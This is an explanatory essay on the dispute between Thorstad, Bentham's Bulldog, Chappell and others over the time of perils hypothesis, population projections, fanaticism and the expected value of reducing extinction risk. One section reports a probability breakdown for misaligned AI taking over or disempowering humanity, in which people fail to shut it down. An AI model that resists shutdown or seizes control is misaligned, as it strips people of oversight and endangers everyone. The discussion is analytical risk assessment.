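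Arepo also suggested that once a civilization has spread to several star systems and can keep spreading, the chance of its complete destruction quickly becomes negligible. This may be a better route to extreme safety than AI. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten that century would be one in ten billion. With this protection, extreme safety is not much less likely than moderate safety, so credence in lower levels of risk should fall far more slowly than the risk itself. But the calculation holds only for dangers that strike each settlement separately. A weapon or a hostile AI that could travel between stars might destroy them all, and the risk from such shared dangers would set a lower limit on the total risk.

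### Short futures and small populations

Bentham's Bulldog's second answer to the first two corrections does not depend on lasting safety. Even a space civilization that was certain to destroy itself after 10,000 years might create immense value first, for instance by running huge numbers of happy digital minds. He allows that, on this view, speeding up the settlement of space might be better than preventing extinction. Either way, he thinks the future would matter far more than the present.

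This gets around Thorstad's claim that pessimists' only clearly viable strategy is to adopt the time of perils hypothesis. How well it works depends on how soon the immense value arrives. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century and each century eventually becomes a billion times as valuable as the present one. If centuries become that valuable after ten centuries, Thorstad's 10% cut is worth about 11 million v. If it takes fifty, the cut is worth only about 1,400v, because humanity will almost certainly be extinct by then. At 1% credence, the first scenario still contributes more than 100,000v, and the second contributes 14v. The reply is therefore strong for anyone who takes seriously the possibility of vast digital populations within a few centuries, but much weaker for anyone who expects them to take millennia.

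The third mistake Thorstad describes is confusing the number of people a region could support with the number likely to live there. Women worldwide had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In most developed countries, the rate has for decades been too low to maintain the population. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the rate settles at 1.66, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. William MacAskill's picture of the future on Earth has 5 × 10^16 people. Some people expect groups with high birth rates to make up a growing share of the population, but Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling fast in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size.

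Thorstad also tests a far more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling the galaxy within a thousand years. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. If settlers expand at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction is the better use of the money as long as the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would more likely fill one planet before leaving for the next. If each step of five light years takes a thousand years, as he assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

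Bentham's Bulldog gives the same kind of answer as before. He doubts that our descendants will try to create as many happy minds as possible, but a 1% chance that they will lowers the expected value by only two orders of magnitude. This answer is very effective here, because even a 1% credence in MacAskill's figure gives an average of 5 × 10^14 future lives, over 16,000 times the demographers' upper figure. Thorstad says that people who reject the pessimistic projections need not go all the way to full capacity. They need not expect full capacity, but a small chance of it can still supply nearly all of the expected value. Ord likewise commented that adding cases of permanent population collapse would hardly change the expected value, and that the better criticism might be to distrust expected value itself.

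The projections also concern human births, whereas Bostrom's 10^52 lives would mostly be digital. Thorstad acknowledges that digital minds programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to fill the space available to them. He adds that people who accept this may want to protect digital populations even if doing so is somewhat worse for human ones, and leaves readers to judge that implication.

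### Larger numbers and infinite value

The argument that a small chance of something enormous dominates an average has no natural stopping point, and Bentham's Bulldog takes it further. He thinks 10^52 is far too low as an expected value. Our descendants might find a way to double the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that would raise the expected number of lives far beyond 10^52. He does not think such futures are likely, but compares the calculation to averaging over a random number that is 99.9% likely to come from a modest range and 0.1% likely to come from an unimaginably large one. For readers who find this excessive, he also gives a more restrained calculation. He starts with 10^30 future lives, gives that figure a 1% chance of being right, and divides by 100 for each of Thorstad's arguments. That leaves 10^24 lives, so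 reducing the risk by one in a billion would still be worth 10^15 lives.

He also says that the expected value of preventing extinction is clearly infinite, since there is some chance that the future will contain infinitely many happy minds. Arepo replied that if one choice has infinite expected value for this reason, every choice does, because the possibility of infinite value exists whether or not you perform the action. Buying bed nets and preventing extinction then both have infinite expected value, so the calculation no longer favours either.

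This objection succeeds against the simple version of the argument. Bentham's Bulldog could instead say that we should prefer whichever action makes infinite value more probable, which may well be preventing extinction. But a 2% chance of infinite value and a 1% chance of it both have infinite expected value, so he would need a further rule for comparing them. He also says that Thorstad "seems to grant" fanaticism for the purposes of the paper. Thorstad grants ordinary expected value reasoning, but in *High risk, low reward* he explicitly resists extending it to tiny chances of infinite value.

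Another commenter, mhendric, thought the arguments might succeed but would make the case for reducing existential risk more complicated. The original case was that dangerous technology threatens a very large future, so we should make it safer. The new case adds that the same technology, if people use it well, could reduce all other risks to zero, and that there is a small chance of a very large population. Funders may find the new case less attractive, and people who do not believe in superintelligence will reject it. According to mhendric, almost no serious cost-effectiveness estimate for a longtermist project takes these complications into account.

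The first of these premises is less new than it looks, because anyone who counted on a billion years of human life was already assuming that risk would fall a long way. Thorstad's corrections made that assumption explicit, which still changes what a donor has to believe. The answer about short-lived civilizations replaces the assumption with another, about how soon vast populations could exist.

### His own estimate of the risk from AI

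Thorstad aims his argument at pessimists, but Bentham's Bulldog is not very pessimistic. He puts the chance that misaligned AI (AI with aims that conflict with ours) will kill or permanently disempower humanity at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out and criticizes his reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10% chance that people never build AI capable of taking over. If they do build it, he gives a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe enough and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that better methods do. If those fail too, he gives a 60% chance that people notice the danger and shut the systems down and, if they don't, a 20% chance that the AI is unable to defeat humanity. The chance that none of these things happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He still defended this estimate in February 2026, on the Doom Debates podcast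 episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026).

Harms objects that one can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and assigning each a moderate probability. The list also leaves out some routes to disaster. Bentham's Bulldog estimates one of these separately, putting the chance that people use AI to cause a catastrophe on the same scale at 8%. His total for AI is therefore around one in ten, about half of Thorstad's 20%.

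Bentham's Bulldog has a lower estimate of the risk, but Thorstad's models still apply to it, and his case depends almost as heavily as a pessimist's on the risk falling. In the Simple Model, the lower estimate doesn't change the value of a 10% relative cut in risk. It only doubles the value of a cut of one percentage point, which is worth about 0.1v if the risk is 10% and 0.05v if it is 20%. Even a constant risk of 2.6% per century would leave humanity about a 7% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically none of lasting a million.

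But he has no reason to accept that the risk is constant. His 2.6% estimate covers the risk from AI at any time up to the very distant future, and much of it concerns whether people can make the first very powerful systems safe. Rendall expects that kind of danger to pass once humanity has survived it. Bentham's Bulldog could still deny that the risk is constant even if Harms is right that the estimate should be several times higher. But he cannot assume that humanity will be safe later just because the present danger is small.

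## Thorstad's answer and the dispute over small probabilities

Thorstad replied on 26 December 2025 with *The nontrivial probability gambit*, which objects to the kind of argument Bentham's Bulldog's post relies on but does not go through the post's calculations. He has long held that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible before considering the evidence, and that the evidence is too weak to make up for this. A defender could challenge either claim. According to Thorstad, some longtermists instead give the hypothesis a modest probability and point out that this is enough to keep the expected value of reducing risk enormous. He calls this the *nontrivial probability gambit*. He thinks that anyone who gives such a strong claim a substantial probability needs to support it with "extensive argument".

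Besides Bentham's Bulldog, Thorstad's example is Chappell (2025), an October post titled *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. Chappell wrote that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so a critic of longtermism has to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly improbable, not just unlikely. The charge fits Bentham's Bulldog better, because he drew a practical conclusion from 10% figures he had simply supposed, while Chappell says he was making a point about method.

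### Christmas carols and many gods

Thorstad compares the gambit to Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should believe in God because there is some chance that God will reward believers infinitely. The usual objection is that there might be a god who punishes believers, or one who rewards only people with a certain name. Defenders of the wager have to answer this by arguing about which gods are more likely to exist, rather than by thinking up more gods who reward belief.

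Thorstad then invents a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which somebody ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. That future would be terrible, so someone who gave the hypothesis a 1% probability could conclude that human survival is bad in expectation. Thorstad would give it a probability below 10^-100. He argues that we dismiss the carols because they are implausible, so we also have to ask how plausible the time of perils is.

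Chappell replied on the same day that he had already made an exception for cases in which opposite possibilities cancel out, and that the carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils. Seven months earlier, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, David Mathers (2025) had asked the forum for a good answer to Thorstad. He was still far from sure that Thorstad was wrong, but he also thought the comparison was poor. He argued that the carols scenario is much more specific, since there are many different ways in which risk could be high for a while and then very low. Longtermists also argue at length that risk is high now, while nobody argues for the carols. His main reason was that humans generally do not want humanity to die out and may keep trying to prevent it for millions of years, while hardly anyone will ever aim at endless carols.

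A commenter called David T thought Chappell had missed part of Thorstad's point. He read Thorstad as saying that when there are very many possible gods, each is improbable unless somebody has evidence for it, not as looking for a terrible future to set against the good one.

Terrible futures could still matter to the calculation. Thorstad also imagines a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time. This is less far-fetched than the carols, because a government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be strong enough to keep a tyrant in power. But unless the good and bad futures nearly balance, a substantial share of the value would remain. If 60% of long futures were good and 40% were equally bad, survival would still be worth a fifth of what it would be if they were all good.

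### Whether tiny probabilities are the default

Thorstad also argues that very low probabilities are normal. People could make countless claims about the far future, many of them mutually exclusive. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims cannot add up to more than one, so most of them must be tiny. He concludes that a strong claim has a trivial probability by default, unless there is an argument for a higher one.

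The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to futures described narrowly. Any exact figure for the world's population in 2100 is very improbable, though the population is quite likely to lie between eight and twelve billion. "Risk will fall very low and stay there" is also a broad description. It covers futures in which AI protects everyone, people have spread to distant stars, or there are defences that nobody has thought of yet. These futures exclude each other, but their combined probability need not be tiny.

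Thorstad has a better case against the strong versions of the hypothesis that produce the highest estimates. He says that these often combine four claims:

- Risk this century is startlingly high, perhaps 10–20%.
- It will fall quickly and dramatically within a few centuries.
- It will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

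Those who hold such versions usually add optimistic assumptions about population and welfare. Thorstad says it is not obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15. He does not give his own figure.

One cannot simply multiply four small probabilities here, because Thorstad's pessimist already accepts that present risk is high, and whatever made risk fall 100,000-fold might well keep it low. But even together, these conditions are not enough to secure the longest futures. If a 20% risk falls by five orders of magnitude, it becomes two in a million per century. Humanity would then have a 98% chance of lasting another million years, but only about one chance in 500 million of lasting another billion. Risk must also stay low "without exception". If one century in every hundred carried a 20% risk, humanity could expect to last only about 500 centuries,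 however safe the other centuries were.

In an earlier forum debate about Thorstad's paper, a critic argued that we should compare the time of perils hypothesis with its main rivals, not with every conceivable future. Humanity has survived for a long time, the critic reasoned, so risk was probably low in the past. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall again, and the critic saw no strong reason to favour the view that it stays high. Another participant replied that risk might also swing up and down or drift at random, and that a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety is only one way it could fall. The critic accepted that this was a large omission and suggested that such general considerations might lower the credence to between 10% and 0.1%, which is still far above 10^-15.

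Toby Crisford made a more ingenious objection in the comments on Chappell's post. Somebody who gives lasting safety a probability of 10^-20 looks wildly overconfident. But somebody who gives it 10% has to believe that if humanity survives to some distant century, its risk of extinction in that century will almost certainly be minute, which also looks overconfident. Crisford withdrew the objection two days later, after realising that the risk only has to fall in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries humanity has already survived. He showed that the expected value of the future is then infinite. Such a fall is natural to expect, because surviving *N* centuries is evidence that the typical risk is not much higher than 1/*N*.

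Crisford's result is correct, but the sum grows extremely slowly. Suppose that humanity survives the first century and that the risk is 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then exactly 1/*N*. If every century is worth *v* and the Earth becomes uninhabitable after ten million centuries, the expected value of the future is

v(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000,000) ≈ 17v.

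If the risk in each century is half as large, the total is about 7,100v. If the risk stays as it was but each century's value is proportional to its number, so the tenth is worth ten times the first, the total is ten million v. So a gradual fall in risk can make the future enormously valuable, but only if the fall is fast enough or later centuries are worth much more than the present one.

### Shedding zeroes

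In *Beyond longtermism*, Thorstad follows a strategy he calls *shedding zeroes*. Longtermists claim that the best ways of improving the far future are many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. Thorstad raises a series of overlapping objections, each of which removes some of those orders of magnitude, so no single objection needs to be decisive.

He had explained the idea in an earlier forum discussion of his time of perils paper. There he agreed that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would make reducing risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. But he asked readers to imagine an opponent who thinks the best longtermist option is 10^15 times better than its best rival. If her credence in the time of perils is 10^-5, the ratio falls to 10^10. It may fall by another factor of ten because her moral theory could be wrong, and by another because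 the future she saves could be bad. A commenter seems to have taken the 10^-5 for Thorstad's own credence rather than the imaginary opponent's, and offered him a bet at 2,000 to 1.

In the December post, Thorstad allows that longtermists might be able to make the gambit once, but doubts that they can make it a dozen times. The table illustrates the effect of repeating it by assuming that each further doubt leaves only a 1% chance that the value is real. It starts from three estimates. Two already include the discounts that Bentham's Bulldog applied in his reply, and the third, the Earth-bound figure, includes the same 100-fold discount.

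| Future lives and reduction in risk | Expected lives saved | After 3 more doubts | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^52 lives, reduction of 10^-20 | 10^26 | 10^20 | 10^14 | 100 |
| 10^30 lives, reduction of 10^-9 | 10^15 | 10^9 | 1,000 | 10^-9 |
| 10^16 lives, reduction of 10^-8 | 10^6 | 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-18 |

Repeated discounts can clearly destroy the case if we start from Bostrom's Earth-bound figure, but the case can withstand far more of them if we start from 10^52. The 100 lives left in the top row are based on an extremely small reduction in risk, whereas a reduction of 10^-8 would leave 10^14 lives.

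The result also depends on how severe the doubts are and whether they overlap. Twelve doubts that each halve the value would divide it by only 4,096, removing fewer than four zeroes. And if advanced AI makes humanity safe, the same AI might make vast digital populations much more likely. Someone who has already discounted for the chance that such AI never arrives should not discount for it again. Thorstad's strategy therefore works only if several doubts are severe and would remain so even if the others were unfounded.

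### Fanaticism and infinite value

Thorstad's main example of repeated use is the post on fanaticism that Bentham's Bulldog published three days after his reply. In it, Bentham's Bulldog compares fanaticism with two alternatives: *discounting* views, on which we should ignore very small probabilities, and *bounded* views, on which value approaches an upper limit as the number of good things grows. His case for acting as a fanatic when unsure rests on a choice between prizes.

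Suppose you think value is equally likely to be bounded or unbounded. You can choose a modest prize of 50,000 units of value that you get only if value is bounded, or a big prize of 10 billion units that you get only if it is unbounded. The big prize seems better. A third option, the long shot, gives you one chance in 10^100 of infinite value if value is unbounded. On the unbounded view, the long shot has infinite expected value, so it beats the big prize. By *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, the long shot also beats the modest prize. He thinks the reasoning still works if you give fanaticism only one chance in ten billion of being correct.

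Michael O'Connor disputed the first step in a comment beneath the post, objecting that it treats value like apples, which anyone can count on a single scale. Bentham's Bulldog replied that he doesn't need a common unit, only cases where an outcome on one theory is clearly better than a different outcome on another theory. But the big prize may not be such a case. If 50,000 units are close to the greatest value that a bounded theory allows, someone who takes that theory seriously may not agree that 10 billion units on another theory count for more. And a person who ignores tiny probabilities might ignore a one-in-ten-billion credence in fanaticism for the same reason.

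Thorstad counts the post as another gambit because it gives some credence to a view that the reader may well reject, and that view then determines the whole conclusion. This is a fair description of the post's structure, but there are arguments for giving the view some credence. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be willing to pass up enormous gains to avoid tiny increases in risk, or give up transitivity. Tarsney (2023) concludes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality.

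Shedding zeroes does not work against a fanatic who gives infinite value some probability, because an infinite expected value remains infinite after any finite number of discounts to 1%. Thorstad sets infinite values aside in the post, so he does not rebut this part of Bentham's Bulldog's position. One problem with it, as Arepo pointed out, is that every available action then seems to have infinite expected value. Expected value theory may fail even if the future is finite. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence supports a probability distribution over possible futures for which the expected value is undefined. In that case, expected value theory alone never ranks one real option above another.

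Repeated doubts raise another problem for people who are not fanatics. Some philosophers think we should ignore probabilities below a threshold. Thorstad cites the Marquis de Condorcet, who put it at around 10^-5, the mathematician Émile Borel, who put it at 10^-6, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who puts it at 5 × 10^-16. (He calls Monton's paper a defence of fanaticism, but ignoring tiny probabilities is a way of rejecting fanaticism.) Longtermists usually reply that the probabilities they rely on are well above any reasonable threshold. Greaves and MacAskill suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI.

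Thorstad answers that this chance shrinks when we combine it with doubts about the time of perils, population and moral theory. If each doubt reduced the chance to 1% of its previous value, six would bring Greaves and MacAskill's figure below Monton's threshold, and one would bring it below Borel's. This assumes that doubts about moral theory count towards the threshold in the same way as doubts about what will happen, which defenders of a threshold need not accept.

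He makes a similar point about moral duties that compete with helping future people. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are high enough, and acting would neither violate a serious moral constraint nor demand too much of us, we ought to choose something close to the best option. This argument requires the far future to be much more important than the alternatives, so fewer discounts to the far future's value are enough to defeat it.

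### What Chappell and Thorstad had written

Thorstad says that Chappell's "primary argumentative move" is to assign probabilities without substantial new evidence. In the discussion beneath Thorstad's post, Chappell called this a misrepresentation. His October post was about a mistake he now calls the *best model fallacy*, which is calculating expected value only from the model of the future judged most likely to be true. This leaves out unlikely models, which can contribute most of the expected value, as a 1% credence in the time of perils did in the calculation with Thorstad's formula.

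Chappell found the mistake in Thorstad's 2022 paper, where Thorstad says that the time of perils hypothesis "is probably false" and concludes that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing risk. The conclusion does not follow, because a hypothesis that is probably false can still have a 10% chance of being true. Chappell used 1% as an illustration, and in a footnote to his post he allows people to assign vanishingly low credences when they sincerely think these are warranted.

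Thorstad replied that he writes differently for different audiences. Academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and many do not accept expected value theory. He does not state his own probabilities in papers because he has not given enough argument to support them, and he calls the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" so that readers can decide for themselves how weak it is. He added that journals most often reject his papers on effective altruism because referees or editors think the views he criticizes are too poor to deserve a reply. He advised Chappell to focus on substantive disagreements rather than "elementary mistakes about multiplication".

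Mathers thought this answer missed Chappell's complaint. Thorstad could have told readers that his argument works only if the hypothesis is extremely improbable, not just unlikely, without giving his own credence. Mathers had at first assumed that Thorstad must understand this, but on rereading the paper he agreed that it does not say so clearly. He also doubted that most philosophers find the hypothesis extremely implausible, and suspected that many would have no idea.

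Chappell makes the stronger case about both texts. But Thorstad did understand the point, since he had granted in the earlier forum discussion that one chance in a million could be enough. The fault lies in how he presented his argument in the paper.

Against Chappell, the commenter TFD pointed out that one very good possibility does not show that the expected value is high, because several moderately bad ones could together offset it, even if none is its exact opposite. Chappell answered that a 1% chance of very high stakes is a high stake "as far as it goes", and that other high stakes might outweigh it. This qualification makes his claim true, but it also means that one credible model does not by itself show that reducing extinction risk has high value overall.

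### Who has to argue for a starting probability

Chappell's deeper objection concerns the burden of proof. He says people can reasonably start from different probabilities, and neither side may treat its own as the default and demand extensive argument from the other. Whoever wants to change the other's mind has to give a reason. Chappell himself finds Shulman's case for lasting stability reasonably plausible, and some of Thorstad's assumptions about what deserves negligible credence very implausible. He also points out that an unlikely event can still be worth preparing for, as when we insure a house against fire.

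By that standard, each side has something to prove. A longtermist who asks a sceptical donor for money needs to give a reason for assigning lasting safety more than a negligible probability, and Bentham's Bulldog offered little beyond the suggestion that advanced AI might bring such safety. But Thorstad set out to persuade committed longtermists on their own assumptions, and he cannot show them that the hypothesis has a probability below one in a billion just by showing that several arguments for it are weak.

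Mathers said he would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's "very low" means less than about 1 in 10,000. Chappell also accepts that enormous stakes can sometimes justify assigning a proportionately tiny probability. He says he is inclined to do this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. But he finds lasting safety much more credible than the mugger's promise.

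### Whether people can change the probability

Even if lasting safety is plausible, a donor may not be able to make it more likely. Vasco Grilo argues in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024) that preventing near-term extinction makes worthless futures less likely, but may mostly make slightly longer futures more likely, rather than astronomically good ones. He raised the point again in reply to Chappell, using the extreme case of an action that removes all extinction risk for ten years but only postpones extinction by one second. With ten billion people alive, that would add about 317 years of human life.

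Chappell replied that preventing some catastrophes would only delay them, but that high estimates of the value of prevention depend on the others. Grilo answered with a calculation in which an action's effect on the probability of a future shrinks exponentially as that future gets better, so that the effect is practically zero for a future of about 10^52 lives. But his formula shrinks the effect by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional life, which nobody has reason to expect. In Thorstad's time of perils model, by contrast, anything that raises humanity's chance of surviving the dangerous period raises the chance of a very long future in the same proportion.

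Grilo's general question is still a good one, because that model assumes that an action in this century leaves later dangers unchanged. The gain from preventing a war would be small if doing so only delayed the war by fifty years. But the gain could last if humanity faces a danger only once, as Rendall thinks may be true of the arrival of very powerful AI.

Grilo also warned against assigning probabilities to models without considering how extreme the models are. He imagined asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the second, the twentieth or the two-hundredth power of distance. If 60% chose the second power, which is correct, and 20% chose each of the others, the average answer would be about 45. Even a small weight on an extreme answer can pull the average far from the truth, which is a good reason to look for evidence before settling on 1%.

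### Later developments

Grilo wrote in late December that he had discussed his doubts with Bentham's Bulldog on a podcast. Bentham's Bulldog does not appear to have published a reply to Thorstad's post in 2026. No publisher appears to have announced *Beyond longtermism*, which Thorstad still called a manuscript when he wrote the post.
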